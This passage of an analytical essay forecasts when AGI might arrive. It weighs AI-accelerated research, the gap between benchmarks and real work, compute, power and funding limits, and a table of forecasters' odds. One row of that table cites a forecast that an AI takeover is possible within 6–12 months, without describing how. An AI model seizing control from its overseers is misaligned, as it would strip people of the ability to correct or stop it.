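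Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself. METR's later report doesn't refute this, because a loop that weak can still make progress much faster for a while. AI that takes over a large part of the work speeds up research straight away, and diminishing returns then slow it down again. Anthropic has had only one year of faster progress, which could come from either a self-sustaining loop or a temporary speedup.

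The next table shows when this disagreement matters. It assumes that progress was running at twice its old pace at the end of October 2026, and that the pace changes each time the company makes as much progress as used to take two years.

| Change in pace after each two years' worth of progress | AGI four years away at the old pace | AGI eight years away at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | April 2028 | September 2028 |
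| Rises by 40% | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| Stays the same | October 2028 | October 2030 |
| Falls by 20% | January 2029 | August 2032 |

If AGI was four years away at the old pace, it arrives before the end of 2029 in every row, and the strength of the feedback loop changes the date by only nine months. If AGI was eight years away, it arrives within three years only if the acceleration compounds. A forecaster who thinks AGI is close can therefore accept Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion and still expect AGI by 2029.

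A slower starting pace pushes back the dates in both columns. At 1.3 times the old pace, with no compounding, four years' worth of progress takes until November 2029 instead of October 2028, and eight years' worth takes until the end of 2032.

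## The gap between test scores and real work

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from tasks that a program can score. Sceptics argue that AI is much worse at the messier work that makes up most jobs, and is improving more slowly at it. If they're right, forecasts based on benchmark trends put AGI too early, even if those trends continue.

### Why tests are easier than jobs

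A benchmark needs clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark right or wrong. Lee points out that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal changes partway through, and colleagues disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. Test designers leave most of this out because they can't score it.

METR's original paper on time horizons lists ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes the list. None of the tasks involved working or competing with other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized a single mistake. METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating this low success rate as the paper's main result.

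Training adds to the bias because companies can train their models on any task that a program can grade, including tasks very similar to the tests.

Making benchmark tasks more realistic solves only part of the problem. Hundreds of experts helped build OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which uses tasks from real jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) still cites it as an example of "searching under the streetlight", or looking where it is easy to see instead of where the answer is likely to be.

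METR measured part of the gap by asking four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected by real developers* reports that they would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, but a meaningful share hadn't fixed the problem.

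Reviewers are inconsistent too. They approved only 68% of the human-written solutions that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted the AI results for this. After the adjustment, the AI approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and 8 minutes by the reviewers' judgement. This sixfold difference equals about 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The study covered models only up to the autumn of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

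### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of AI doing real research work. It uses an AI classifier to review its researchers' sessions with coding agents, judge whether the agent succeeded, and estimate how long a person would have taken. In its September report, over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours needed at least one human intervention. Its November update estimated how often agents succeeded on their own.

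| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used OpenAI's records and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to find the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's own figure was lower, and he raised it to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

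He then estimated the 80% horizon that the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would predict. The prediction was about 9 hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about 6 hours at Google, 41 times the real figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. The real horizon at OpenAI had grown more slowly than these projections since June, so the gap was widening.

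A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Part of the factor comes from a difference in how people measure human time. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to 10 times faster. Dividing 33 by 10 leaves a factor of 3.3, or about seven months. A forecaster who already requires a very long METR horizon because newcomers are slow should use the smaller correction.

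We can roughly check Naam's claim about growth against OpenAI's published success rates. If success falls with task length along the S-shaped curve METR uses, and typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, only slightly slower than METR's benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

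OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible with Naam's reading but can't confirm it. The 80% horizon estimate depends on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If the two October success rates were each wrong by one percentage point in opposite directions, the 80% horizon could be from 9 to 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to such errors, though similar ones in both months could put its doubling time between about three and eight months.

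An 80% horizon can also stay short for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. If 15% of requests are ambiguous or impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Researchers may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the improvement. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the rise in success.

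The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Coding was not the agents' best category, even though programming tests have driven much of the optimism about AI.

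### Reliability over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, because 0.95^20 is about 0.36. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of reliability.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 |
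| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

An agent can therefore score very well on short tests and still be useless for a long project. But by the same arithmetic, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the manageable task ten times as long.

The calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail and that all steps are equally hard. OpenAI's results don't fit those assumptions. By this calculation, agents that complete 46% of tasks in the 2–4 hour range should complete about 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46 × 0.46), but they complete 35%. In March the calculation would have predicted 5%, and the real figure was 13%.

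One likely reason is that agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but fixes four out of five errors, only 1% of steps are left with an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Another reason is that some long tasks are easy, while some short ones are too hard for the model however carefully it works.

Repeated attempts can also make up for poor reliability. An agent with a 36% chance of success has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a model often fails the same task every time. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with good tests can do this in seconds, but a manager with five business strategies may not know for years which was right.

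### Productivity in practice

Even an unreliable agent can save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and the researcher does the work by hand whenever the agent fails. If explaining the task and checking the result take half an hour, the average time falls to 2.1 hours. If they take an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than working without the agent.

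In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. AI made them 19% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* still lists the slowdown beside METR's fast-rising time horizons.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. In February 2026 it estimated that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took only 4% less time. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The slowdown from early 2025 is poor evidence about current tools, but the developers' mistaken belief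 that AI had sped them up is still good reason to distrust self-reported gains.

Faster coding doesn't necessarily produce much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work. Design, review, testing and coordination could account for the rest. The extra code may also have been less useful than the old.

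Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents handled the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results. The study's two cases are too few to estimate how often experts would accept AI research, but they show that an agent can do all the technical work on a project and still produce research that experts reject.

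These studies are much better evidence about the value of AI today than about the date of AGI. If AI does 90% of a job and people do the rest, output may rise only modestly, but it could rise sharply once AI learns to do the last 10%. Weak productivity figures in 2026 would be likely whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2045, so their likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than sceptics tend to assume.

### Abilities that AI may still lack

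Some sceptics expect more than a delay. They argue that current models lack abilities that more training of the same kind won't supply.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, names learning from experience as one of these. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* explains that people apply what they learn to later situations, while a model doesn't automatically update its knowledge when it encounters something new. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the same criticism in October 2025.

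The lack of this ability may explain much of Naam's gap, because a model that starts each task afresh is a newcomer to every project. If experience makes people up to 10 times faster, a model without it needs a METR horizon up to 10 times longer to replace them. A tenfold increase takes about 13 months at the current pace. A company can reduce the disadvantage by giving the model notes, documents and old code. Current models can also learn the rules of simple games within a task, though Epoch AI's board-game results suggest this kind of learning is still limited.

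Poor long-term memory is a related weakness. Hassabis says that AI assistants lose track of important information over long conversations and tasks, even though they can now take in much more text at once. Some of this seems fixable with better software around the model, since GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But ARC-AGI-3's games are short compared with a job, where an employee has to remember why the team rejected an idea eight months ago.

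Researchers have few good tests of memory over such long periods. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews some unusual attempts, including simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Rob Wiblin, who presents the review, considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

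Hassabis also thinks that models need to reason more consistently, since they can solve very hard mathematics problems and still make basic logical mistakes. Mother Jones reports that in November one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. Even if the proof is correct, we could infer little from it about how often the same model makes simple mistakes in ordinary office tasks. OpenAI's success rates range from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work, which suggests that consistency has improved much less than peak ability.

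Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable because they generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Astra did well on new games but much worse on ExploitBench when the test used recent vulnerabilities. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that systems trained mainly on text lack a proper model of the physical world and can't plan well in it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on a simulated robotics test, so this weakness is shrinking. It also matters less if the definition of AGI excludes physical work.

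Research judgement, or taste, matters most for the feedback loop between AI and AI research. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind September's GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers in pretraining said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

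METR tested original research more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. People need roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

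The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. METR estimated that the models were cheaper than people only for budgets below $3,300 at best, and that some models weren't cheaper at any budget. These estimates are very uncertain, and METR ran the test before the strongest models of late 2026 were available.

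In their November report, Kinniment and colleagues found some progress in judgement, although METR's staff had no use for the evaluations that the models designed. Naam welcomed the report as a step towards more realistic tests. Newsroom America reports that the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish, so forecasters may not get a reliable doubling time for judgement before AGI arrives.

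### How much the gap should change a forecast

Defenders of short timelines reply that companies take years to make good use of a new technology. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for AI autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand work over. Slow adoption could explain why AI has had a modest effect on the economy as a whole, but it can't explain most of the failures at OpenAI, where agents still fail at more than half of the tasks in the 2–4 hour range. Staff there are enthusiastic users, and by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May.

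AI can speed up research without doing a researcher's whole job. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

Those answers imply a rough speed-up if we assume, as Cotra does, that labour and computing power matter equally. A team that lost 40% of its staff would work at 77% of its old speed, so agents that make up for that loss make research about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about computing power gives 1.2 times. Since software accounts for only part of AI progress, either figure would make overall progress about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index is consistent with this.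 It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 1.17 times Epoch's rate of 14 points for the frontier, though TechRadar notes that the two indices use different benchmarks.

So the reply is right, but the effect at OpenAI looks much smaller than the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic. Some of the difference may come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR disagrees about the role of computing power, and outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. For the frontier as a whole, OpenAI's figures support an estimate at the lower end of the previous section's range of 1.3 to 1.7, or perhaps below it.

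Defenders of short timelines can also point to gaps that have closed. In October 2025 Karpathy dismissed the output of AI agents as slop. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that by December, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy thought his profession was being "dramatically refactored". In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made in January 2026 for the end of the year already seemed much too conservative a month later. These reversals are good evidence against confident claims that AI will never do something. But they mostly concern programming, where companies can train models on automatic tests, so they are weaker evidence about judgement or learning on the job.

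The gap is therefore better treated as a delay of uncertain length than as a barrier. Naam's comparison suggests a delay of 7 to 20 months, depending on how much of the difference comes from people's familiarity with their own projects. In the wide forecast from the first section, AGI had a 29% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. A 7-month delay would lower that to about 23%, and a 20-month delay to about 11%. Forecasters who have already allowed for messy work, for example by adding years between the automated coder and AGI, should adjust less or not at all.

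The delay would grow if real-world ability kept improving more slowly than benchmark scores, as Naam expects. Readers can check this within a year against OpenAI's success rates. OpenAI's agents should complete half of all tasks in the 4–8 hour range by about May 2027 if the 50% horizon on real tasks keeps doubling every five months, but not until late 2027 if it doubles every ten months.

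## Compute, power and money through 2029

The forecasts so far extend trends from years when companies kept multiplying the compute they used to train their best models. If that growth slows, AI progress should slow too, unless better software makes up the difference.

### Effective compute

Forecasters combine hardware and software in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

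Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. If a new training method produces an equally capable model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need and when a leading company will have that much. In August they changed their model so that software improvements count only after a company has trained a new AI with them, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

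Suppose physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, so effective compute grows 15x. If physical compute growth fell to 2x, effective compute would grow only 6x. Capability tends to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the two growth rates should be compared by their logarithms. Log 6 is 66% of log 15, so progress would be about a third slower, and a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every six. To keep the old pace, algorithms would have to improve 7.5x a year instead of 3x.

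### How long fivefold growth can last

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The cost of training has grown 3.5x a year, so each year a dollar has bought about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. The largest known training run is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. On the 5x trend, the largest run today would be about ten times that size.

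Companies got this growth from better chips, more chips and longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a company that starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake a rival that began too early. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and compute growth could slow after 2027 once runs reach their maximum length. Without that third, compute would grow about 2.9x a year instead of 5x. In the example above, effective compute would then grow 8.8x a year and progress would be a fifth slower. Companies could make up for this by adding chips faster.

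How fast the leading AI developers can increase their compute depends on how many chips the world makes. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so these developers can still grow their compute faster than total production by taking a larger share. Within a few years they may be unable to increase that share any further, and after that their compute can grow only about as fast as production does.

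Spending plans give a rough idea of that pace. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). That would be about 1.6 times the 2026 total, or less if the bank's figure covers more than these four companies. If each dollar again buys 1.4 times as much compute, the companies would buy about 2.3 times as much compute in 2027 as in 2026.

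A developer whose compute grew 5x a year while total purchases grew 2.3x would more than double its share every year. Starting from 5% of the total, it would need about half after three years. Epoch AI says growth in training compute appears set to continue through 2030, but this is hard to reconcile with its point about total production. Growth of around 3x a year looks more likely for 2028 and 2029.

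One company could still grow much faster than the average, and it takes only one to build the first AGI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times.

### Power, memory and data

The largest AI data centres now draw almost a gigawatt, which Epoch AI compares to the demand of a million American homes. If training runs stop getting longer and compute per watt improves 1.4x a year, growing training compute 5x a year would require power to grow about 3.6x a year. Power for a training run would then rise from one gigawatt at the end of 2026 to 46 by the end of 2029. Even if compute per watt doubled every year, the 2029 run would need 16 gigawatts. If compute grew only 2x a year and compute per watt improved 1.4x, it would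 need about 3.

Companies can spread a training run across several sites, and their current runs may use much less than a gigawatt. But power stations and grid connections usually take years to build, so the 46-gigawatt case looks close to impossible and the 3-gigawatt case looks manageable.

Microsoft's capital spending was $45 billion in the third quarter, about $5 billion less than planned, because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late (UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！* (2026)). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, also expects higher memory and storage costs to push up spending in the first half of 2027. When memory gets more expensive, capital spending can rise faster than the compute it buys.

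Companies may also run short of training tasks that software can grade, especially outside programming. The shortage would widen the gap between test scores and performance on real work before it stopped progress on tests.

METR's finding of no major bottleneck within 12 months is consistent with this, because most of these limits would not constrain progress until 2028 or later.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

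Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 3x to 60x a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5x from the growth in METR's time horizon that training compute can't explain. The 95% interval is wide, from about 2x to 37x, partly because the paper measures the effect of compute on only two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

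The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is an easier kind of progress. A company can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a shortcut known as distillation. This greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce old capabilities but doesn't help anyone build the larger model.

Estimates based on the cost of running models differ again, because they include cheaper chips. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5–10x a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch warns that distilled models tend to do better on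 benchmarks than elsewhere, so the true fall may be smaller.

The low estimates are the better guide to when the first AGI will arrive, because its developer will have no stronger model to copy. The choice of estimate also affects how much a compute slowdown matters.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Effective compute growth with 5x compute | With 2x compute | Slowdown in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
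| 3x | 15x | 6x | 34% |
| 10x | 50x | 20x | 23% |
| 60x | 300x | 120x | 16% |

### If algorithms need compute too

The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues argue that they wouldn't, because finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments, and ever more of it as good ideas get harder to find. In their model, slower compute growth therefore slows both parts of effective compute, and the time horizon grows in proportion:

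future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They checked part of this by comparing smaller and larger models from the same family, which share the same algorithms. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude. It flattened somewhat for the largest models. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would cause longer delays.

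Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, which implied slower compute growth from about 2028. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date at 80% success was seven years later than on the simple trend.

Those dates are now outdated, because the study started from a doubling time of seven months and the horizon has grown much faster since. OpenAI has also raised its compute target, from the $600 billion it gave investors in February 2026 to $856 billion by July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The next table applies the same reasoning to the current pace, with the horizon doubling every four months until compute growth falls from 5x to 2x a year at the start of 2028.

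| Horizon | No slowdown | Slower compute, algorithms unaffected | Slower compute and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | May 2027 | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| One year at 50% | July 2028 | October 2028 | March 2029 |
| Three years at 50% | January 2029 | August 2029 | June 2030 |
| One year at 80% | April 2029 | December 2029 | January 2031 |

A forecaster who thinks a one-month horizon is enough for an automated coder can ignore the slowdown, but it could add almost two years to the forecast of someone who requires a one-year horizon at 80% reliability.

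The last column leaves out research labour. When Whitfill and colleagues included human staff, halving compute growth slowed horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6x a year, and AI labour could grow far faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40-hour horizon would meet that threshold. The middle column is closer to the truth if AI labour can find better algorithms with fewer experiments, and the last column is closer if experiments are the constraint.

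### Ord's argument for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, even if companies keep buying chips, because he thinks extra compute will improve models less than it used to.

His evidence includes a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its early reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much compute for inference, which means letting the finished model reason for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in inference compute therefore raised the score about twice as much as the same increase in reinforcement learning compute. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

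Ord argues that once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, companies can no longer get cheap gains from it and have to rely on longer reasoning. Unlike training, which is a one-time cost, longer reasoning costs them money every time someone uses the model.

Ord has suggested that compute scaling might matter about half as much as before. If that means half of compute's logarithmic contribution, 5x growth in compute would count as about 2.2x. With algorithms improving 3x a year, overall progress would be 30% slower.

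Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and the slopes are estimated from a few points. A newer training method had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable tests, though with much less compute than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it cost so little.

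Epoch argues more convincingly that high running costs don't last. If the first AI able to build a complex piece of software costs $50,000 per use, and that cost falls tenfold each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A company that can use AGI only at great expense in 2028 might therefore use it widely by 2030. But the later fall doesn't make the first use cheaper, so it affects the spread of AGI more than its arrival.

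Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raised a related worry, that METR's trend might depend on spending ever more per task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* answers that longer tasks naturally cost more, for people as well as AI. If an agent does a $100 job for $5 and later a $1,000 job for $50, its cost has risen tenfold but is still 5% of a person's. Redwood Research's separate analysis of METR's data finds that this ratio hasn't risen from one frontier model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

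This is good evidence that higher running costs didn't produce the time-horizon trend, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning will keep producing gains at a much larger scale. The steady progress of 2026 doesn't settle that question either, since Ord expected only a little slowing before 2027.

### Whether revenue can carry the spending

Anthropic comes closest to covering its own costs. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, so the third quarter brought in about $16.9 billion. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from roughly 150% in the second quarter to 46% in the third. Even at 46% a quarter, revenue would grow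 4.5x a year, faster than the cost of training frontier models has been rising.

OpenAI is much less financially secure. Its quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The company is on course to burn $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion (CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026)). It has over $100 billion in cash, according to DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026), enough for about two and a half years at the 2027 rate. If revenue only doubled and costs stayed as planned, the cash would last about 16 months.

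Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn today. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing raised another $81.3 billion. That is enough to survive a bad year, but meeting the commitments would take several more years of rapid growth.

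The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are also under financial strain. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from $36 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about minus $45 billion a year later (Finance.ua). In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months (PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026)). PYMNTS also surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

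Rental prices for chips rose 30% in four months early in 2026, which Todd saw as a possible sign that AI was making compute more valuable. By December, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates. Lower rates help AI companies that rent chips but give cloud companies less reason to build.

Revenue and the cash already raised can probably cover the spending through 2027. After that, the plans work only if sales keep multiplying, and a year in which sales only doubled could frighten lenders.

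### What a funding reversal would do to the odds

A drop in funding would affect research mainly in 2028 and 2029, because companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use in 2027 and existing chips would keep running. A company short of money could also move chips from serving customers to research, though it would lose revenue.

The table shows how the wide forecast from the first section, which gave AGI a 29% chance by the end of 2029, changes if compute growth slows from the start of 2028. It again assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year unless the slowdown affects them too.

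| Compute growth from 2028 | AGI by the end of 2029, algorithms unaffected | AGI by the end of 2029, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 29% | 29% |
| 2.9x a year | 25% | 22% |
| 2x a year | 22% | 17% |
| None | 16% | 8% |

Compute growth of about 2.9x is plausible even without a financial crisis, so forecasters who have extended current trends should lower their estimates by roughly 4 to 7 points. Those who already expect compute growth to slow shouldn't subtract this again.

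A reversal that cut growth to 2x would lower the forecast by another 3 to 5 points. A 30% chance of that reversal would lower it by only 1 or 2 points. A complete stop would lower it much more, but nearly every large buyer would have to stop expanding at once. The odds for the end of 2028 are less sensitive, because a slowdown that began in January 2028 would have only one year to affect them. Even a complete stop, if it didn't affect algorithmic progress, would lower them from 18% to about 12%.

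## The odds forecasters now give, and how their earlier forecasts did

Forecasters who have seen all of these trends and limits still give very different odds. The table dates each forecast because several came before METR's November report on Anthropic. An asterisk marks a figure derived from a forecaster's published numbers or wording. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, was speaking for himself.

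| Forecaster | Date | Target and conditions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR, with no substantial deliberate slowdown | Over 50% by the end of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% by the end of 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Something close to SAR, if nobody slows down | Perhaps 75–85% by the end of 2028* |
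| Christiano | November 2026 | Takeover by AI | Possible within 6–12 months, no percentage |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Company goal of March 2028 |
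| Hassabis | 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029, no percentage |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Just over 50% by the end of 2028* |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | About 26% by the end of 2028, 33% by the end of 2029* |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI on sale, and recognised by the panel | About 6% by the end of 2029* |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | About 7% by the end of 2029* |
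| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines that beat people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away |
| Marcus | September 2026 | AGI | No date, but denies that GPT-6 Astra qualifies |
| LeCun | September 2026 | Human-level AI | No date, but says language models won't get there |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. Together, these imply a 40% chance by 2050. If that 40% is spread evenly over the years from the survey to 2050, the chance by the end of 2029 is 6%. This is likely too high, because people who expect AGI around the middle of the century probably give the next few years less than an even share. The superforecasters, whom the institute values for their record on geopolitical questions, had a median date of 2047. The same calculation gives 7% for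 them, assuming they also saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100.

The median for Metaculus's harder question was October 2032. The estimates assume that the crowd's 25% date was still October 2028, as in autumn 2025, and that the probability rises in a straight line between the two dates.

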